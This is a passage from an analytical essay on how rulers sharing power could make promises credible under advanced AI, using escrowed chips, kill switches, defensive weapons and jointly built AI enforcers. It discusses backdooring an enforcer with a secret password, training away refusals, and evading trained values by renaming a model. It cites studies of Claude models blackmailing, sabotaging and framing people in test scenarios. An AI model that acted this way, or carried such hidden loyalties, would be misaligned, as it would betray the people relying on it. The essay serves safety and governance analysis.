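| 20% | 29% | 50% | 29% |

If a takeover would destroy very little, the guarantee must cover a wide gap, and the rulers have little room to disagree about its size.

The guarantee doesn't have to be perfect. In the earlier calculation, B had to be at least 79% likely to keep a promise of 40%. If A's satisfaction grows only with the square root of its income, 48% is enough, because A then cares much more about keeping a decent share than about winning everything.

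### Costly gestures, reputation and changing intentions

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest ask how a country with a decisive lead in AI could convince its rivals that it would not use the lead to destroy them. They write about the United States and foreign governments, so applying their answers to A and B is an extrapolation. Even for states, they think it would be difficult for the United States to make a believable promise if its rivals were sure that it would gain the lead and use it against them.

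B could try to show that it is sincere by destroying some of its own wealth, such as its palaces. This is a sunk cost, because B cannot recover it whatever it does later. A sunk cost can show sincerity if only a sincere ruler would accept it, but here an aggressive ruler gains more from being left alone than a sincere one does. Suppose B offers A all of this year's spoils and 40% of them afterwards. A sincere B would get 11.4 from the deal and 10.6 from a fight, so it would destroy at most 0.8 to make A believe it. An aggressive B that planned to cut A's share to 10% next year would get 17.1 from the deal, so it would destroy up to 6.5. An aggressive B would therefore copy any gesture that a sincere B was willing to make. Spreading the cost over future years doesn't help if B bears it whether or not it keeps its word.

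In Patell and Guest's model, a penalty that B suffers only if it breaks its word prevents a betrayal if it is at least as large as an aggressive ruler's gain from that betrayal. Even an aggressive B then keeps the promise, so A doesn't have to work out whether B is aggressive. In the example, keeping a promise of 34% is worth 13.3 to B next year, attacking A is worth 16.0, and cutting A's share to 10% without a fight is worth 18.0. A penalty of 2.7 would prevent an attack, but preventing both betrayals would take 4.7, or nearly five years of the whole state's spoils.

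Damage to B's reputation is unlikely to hurt B that much, because a ruler who no longer needs the others has little to fear from their anger. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gained from it. They still expect some harm, since a country may prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant. B has a smaller audience, consisting mainly of C once machines have replaced the generals and officials. C's disapproval matters only while C is strong enough to act on it.

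B's intentions may also change as its power grows. Patell and Guest point out that officials have never experienced anything close to such power, so rivals may assume the worst, and that someone else may be in charge by the time it is gained. In their model, the rival holds back only if the chance of a change in intentions is no greater than the losses from a preventive war divided by the losses from a betrayal. For a promise of 40%, this matches the 79% threshold above, so A strikes if it thinks B, or B's heir, is more than 21% likely to turn on it. Even if A has worked with B for twenty years and knows B's character better than most governments know a foreign leader's, it has never seen how B behaves with nobody to fear.

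Patell and Guest also list measures a government could adopt soon, including holding regular talks, appointing people with a record of restraint, and giving the legislature more control over the use of force. They think none of these would be enough alone, though several together might be.

Such rules need careful wording. A 2014 American bill on consulting Congress about wars covered any "significant armed conflict", defined as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack by machines that ended within an afternoon could fall outside that definition. A pact among co-rulers that banned the use of troops would have a similar gap, because B could remove A by changing a few permissions.

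### Chips that somebody else can destroy

Compute held in escrow could provide a larger penalty. In Patell and Guest's version, the United States would house many of its AI chips in a place it had little control over. It could use them remotely, but its hosts could seize or destroy them if it broke its promise. If the United States deposited money instead, it would eventually expect the money back, and an aggressive government could wait until then to break its promise. Chips could stay in escrow indefinitely because their owner can still use them.

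It is hard to say how much B should deposit. Patell and Guest warn that an amount that is large today could be trivial to a country that AI had made enormously rich. B could partly solve this by depositing enough chips to produce a fixed fraction of the spoils, though it would have to keep adding new chips as the old ones became obsolete. In the example, permanently losing chips that produced 26% of the spoils would be enough to hold B to a promise of 34%.

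But B could rebuild, and it would still gain by breaking the promise even if it lost its entire income for two years and then recovered fully. The escrow would deter B much more if losing the chips also ended B's lead over A, so the chips B uses for AI research would make a better deposit than the ones that earn money.

B might also use its new strength to take the chips back. Patell and Guest reply that the holder could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed B attacking the rival. B would therefore have to defeat the holder and the rival at the same time, which is harder than defeating the rival alone.

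This safeguard assumes an independent holder with its own territory and guards, and co-rulers may not have one. If A's guards held the chips, B could arrest A and storm the building in a single operation. Until then, A could threaten to destroy the chips whenever it wanted a larger share. C could hold the chips instead, but B might bribe C, or C might destroy the chips to get ahead of both. A foreign government would be harder for B to overpower, but it would gain leverage over the whole ruling group and might not care whether B removed A. If the co-rulers governed the whole world, no foreign government would exist.

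A machine could take the place of the holder. Patell and Guest describe a switch that would cut the power to crucial military data centres when it detected a first strike by their owner. They compare it to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which a participant's report of a serious violation would automatically restore UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

The designers of such a switch would have to decide whether anyone could override it. An override would let a ruler who had already won force the others to call off the punishment, but without one, a false alarm could destroy the data centres. The danger of a false alarm is greater with three rulers, because C would benefit from causing one. C could have A kidnapped, frame B, and let the switch destroy B's lead. A could stage its own arrest for the same reason.

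### Weapons that can only defend

If B's weapons could fire only after somebody had attacked B, B couldn't use them to strike first. Patell and Guest call this idea active shields and take it from Eric Drexler's 1987 book *Engines of Creation*. Active shields are a foreclosure guarantee, a step taken now that makes a later betrayal impossible or very hard, rather than just harmful to the betrayer.

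The guarantee works only if the rival can confirm that the weapons have this limit, and only if the owner has few other weapons without it. The weapons also have to be hard to fool. Their owner might fake an attack to unlock them, while an enemy might hide a real one to keep them locked. When the two sides negotiate over what counts as an attack, each has a reason to propose a test that it secretly knows how to beat.

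Simpler limits are harder to fool. A drone that shuts down outside a fixed area only has to detect its location, without working out who started the fight. Governments already put locks on nuclear weapons to prevent unauthorised launches, which suggests that technical limits on weapons can work. But those locks restrain individuals, and the government that owns the weapons can still fire them.

B could build robots that shut down if they entered A's residence, A's data centre or the power station that supplies both. This would help against an armed raid by those robots, but B could still freeze A's accounts, lock A out of the state's AI or send human police. A rule that weapons may fire only in response to an attack also works better between states than within a government. Governments arrest people routinely, so a weapon guarding A would have to judge whether an arrest warrant was genuine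 or the start of a coup.

### AI systems that refuse to take part

If the whole state ran on AI systems that refused to help remove A, B would have to find people or other systems to do it. Patell and Guest distinguish between systems that lack dangerous abilities and systems that have them but refuse to use them. Removing dangerous abilities is difficult because they may come with general competence. Even a model with no knowledge of weapons could invent something that B later turned into one.

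Refusals are also unreliable. Users can still get models to do things developers trained them not to do, and anyone who has the weights can cheaply train a refusal away. B has the weights, so A would need proof that the systems running the state were still the ones it had inspected. Hardware guarantees like those described earlier might one day provide that proof.

Patell and Guest suggest that the documents specifying how American models should behave include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in treaties. The equivalent rule for co-rulers is harder to write. A model that refused every order directed against A would put A above the law. If the model instead followed all lawful orders, B could change the law to make orders against A lawful.

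### An enforcer that serves all the rulers

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, are much more optimistic about what AI could eventually enforce. They argue that people with different values could agree on a compromise, jointly build AI systems whose goal is to uphold it, and give those systems enough military power to do so. They think such an institution could pursue almost any goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years if most of the world's economic and military powers set it up. They claim this will be feasible once AI can match people at every task, but they don't claim it is likely.

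Human institutions change partly because their members die or change their minds. Software can last much longer, because an institution can store copies in many places and use error correction to keep them exact. To settle a hard case, the institution could start several fresh copies of its original AI judge, brief each one differently and let them discuss the answer. It could also regularly reset its working systems to a version it had already tested.

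Such an enforcer would give co-rulers the court they lack. It would also address Paine's point that a ruler who receives power in a deal may use it to attack. If the enforcer always sided with the victim of a betrayal, it would protect A without helping A attack B.

The enforcer could be weaker than B, because it could ally with A. Suppose B is eight times as capable as A, allies can add their capabilities, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the total (m = 1). If B transferred 17% of its capability to the enforcer, A and the enforcer would together have a 0.26 chance of beating B, just enough for an acceptable division of the spoils to exist. If B could set the terms of every later division, it would have to transfer about 29%.

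The rulers might fear such a court for the reason Boix and Svolik give, though a machine enforcer with no ambitions of its own might worry them less. It would have to meet four conditions:

1. The enforcer reliably does what the rulers agreed, even in a crisis unlike anything in its training.
2. Every ruler can verify this, including the weakest.
3. Nobody has a secret model that could defeat the enforcer.
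4. Every system that replaces the enforcer keeps the same promise.

*AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that nobody has yet met the first condition, but argues that an institution like this needs only a fairly easy version of alignment, because its systems don't have to be superhuman. If the institution already dominates the world, it can also ban competing AI and take as long as it needs to study its own. Co-rulers in the middle of a power shift would lack the dominance and the time to do this.

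The second condition is hardest for A, the ruler who most needs protection. The tests in *AGI and Lock-in* work best when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test, but A's AI is well behind B's. B could also train the enforcer to change sides when it receives a secret password, such as the factors of an enormous number, which the enforcer could easily check but A's testers could never guess.

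The rulers could avoid some of this by building the enforcer from an older model that A could examine thoroughly. But B's newest model might then be able to hack it. The enforcer has to be both simple enough for A to check and strong enough to resist B, and meeting both requirements becomes harder as B's lead grows. Co-rulers who wanted an enforcer would do best to build it while their models were still about equally good.

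To meet the third condition, the rulers would have to track large amounts of compute, which raises the monitoring difficulties described earlier. *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that its institution might have to forbid anyone from developing better AI than its own. Co-rulers would probably resist such a ban if they feared falling behind a foreign country.

For the fourth condition, Patell and Guest suggest systems that refuse to help build any successor without the same guarantee. Even a small failure rate adds up over many generations of systems. Suppose B has promised A a 40% share after this year, and A's share falls permanently to 10% if the guarantee ever fails. A should accept only if the chance of failure is below about 1.3% a year. If the rulers replaced the enforcer four times a year, each replacement could have at most about a 1 in 300 chance of losing the guarantee.

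But the guarantee may not have to last forever. Patell and Guest note that rivals who expect to catch up need reassurance only until they do. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that an institution could first make itself stable for a few decades and extend that period later. Waiting to extend it would leave time to correct mistakes in the rules. A system that resisted all later changes would preserve those mistakes, along with any rule that one ruler had slipped in.

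A lasting agreement between co-rulers could also be very bad for everyone else. *AGI and Lock-in* lists foreign intervention, the deaths of leaders and internal rebellion among the causes of past regimes' collapse, and argues that advanced AI could eliminate all of them. If the rulers also no longer had to fear each other, the people they governed might have no way left to remove them.

### Whether trained values hold in new situations

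Experiments with current models give some idea of how far developers are from meeting the first condition. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional situations where the models could achieve a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The researchers then compared several ways of training this behaviour out.

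The most obvious method was to train a model on examples of good behaviour in very similar situations. About 10,000 such examples reduced Claude Sonnet 4's rate of misbehaviour from 22% to only 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the examples also included explicit reasoning about ethics and values. Conversations in which the model advised people about their own ethical dilemmas worked best, reducing the rate to about 1%. A set of test-like examples 28 times as large had the same effect. The model trained on the conversations also did better on a broader audit.

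Training a model on cases that resemble its tests can make it seem safer than it is. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, and it almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Likewise, if B trained the enforcer on staged coups, the enforcer might pass every rehearsal A could think of and still fail in a real coup that looked different. Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that teaching the enforcer why the agreement matters would work better.

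Good behaviour can also depend on the role a model plays. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so B might get around a trained promise by giving the model a new identity. In another experiment, training on stories about well-behaved AI and documents about Anthropic's constitution (its statement of how Claude should behave) reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. This kind of improvement survived later training, which is encouraging for the fourth condition, but 19% is still far too high for an enforcer.

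These tests used older models and measured whether a model misbehaved on its own initiative. An enforcer would also have to resist a ruler who deliberately tried to make it betray someone and could keep trying. If the enforcer gave in 1% of the time and each attempt was independent, B would have a 63% chance of succeeding within a hundred attempts.

A would also have to inspect the enforcer's whole training history. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could still adopt different values, because developers had earlier trained them on documents describing different values. If B let A watch only the last stage of training, A could see nothing wrong and still end up with an enforcer that favoured B.

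*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports more encouraging results. AI agents looked for ways to correct ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best fixes worked on a test the agents had not trained against, in longer audits and in models up to 4.7 times as large. They also outperformed fixes by 28 experienced human researchers. This suggests that a good method could carry over to larger successors. But these problems had public tests that the agents could use to measure their progress. A coup against A would happen only once, and nobody could be sure that a test resembled it.

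Lindsey (2026), whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also expects it to become harder to catch problems by reading what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, can solve many more problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning.

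A could therefore learn less and less from reading the enforcer's written reasoning. Lindsey's team is developing tools that examine a model's internal activity directly, which might reveal a hidden loyalty that the text didn't. To use them on the enforcer, A would need access to its inner workings. If B had built the enforcer from its best model, B would have to show A the technology it had refused to share.
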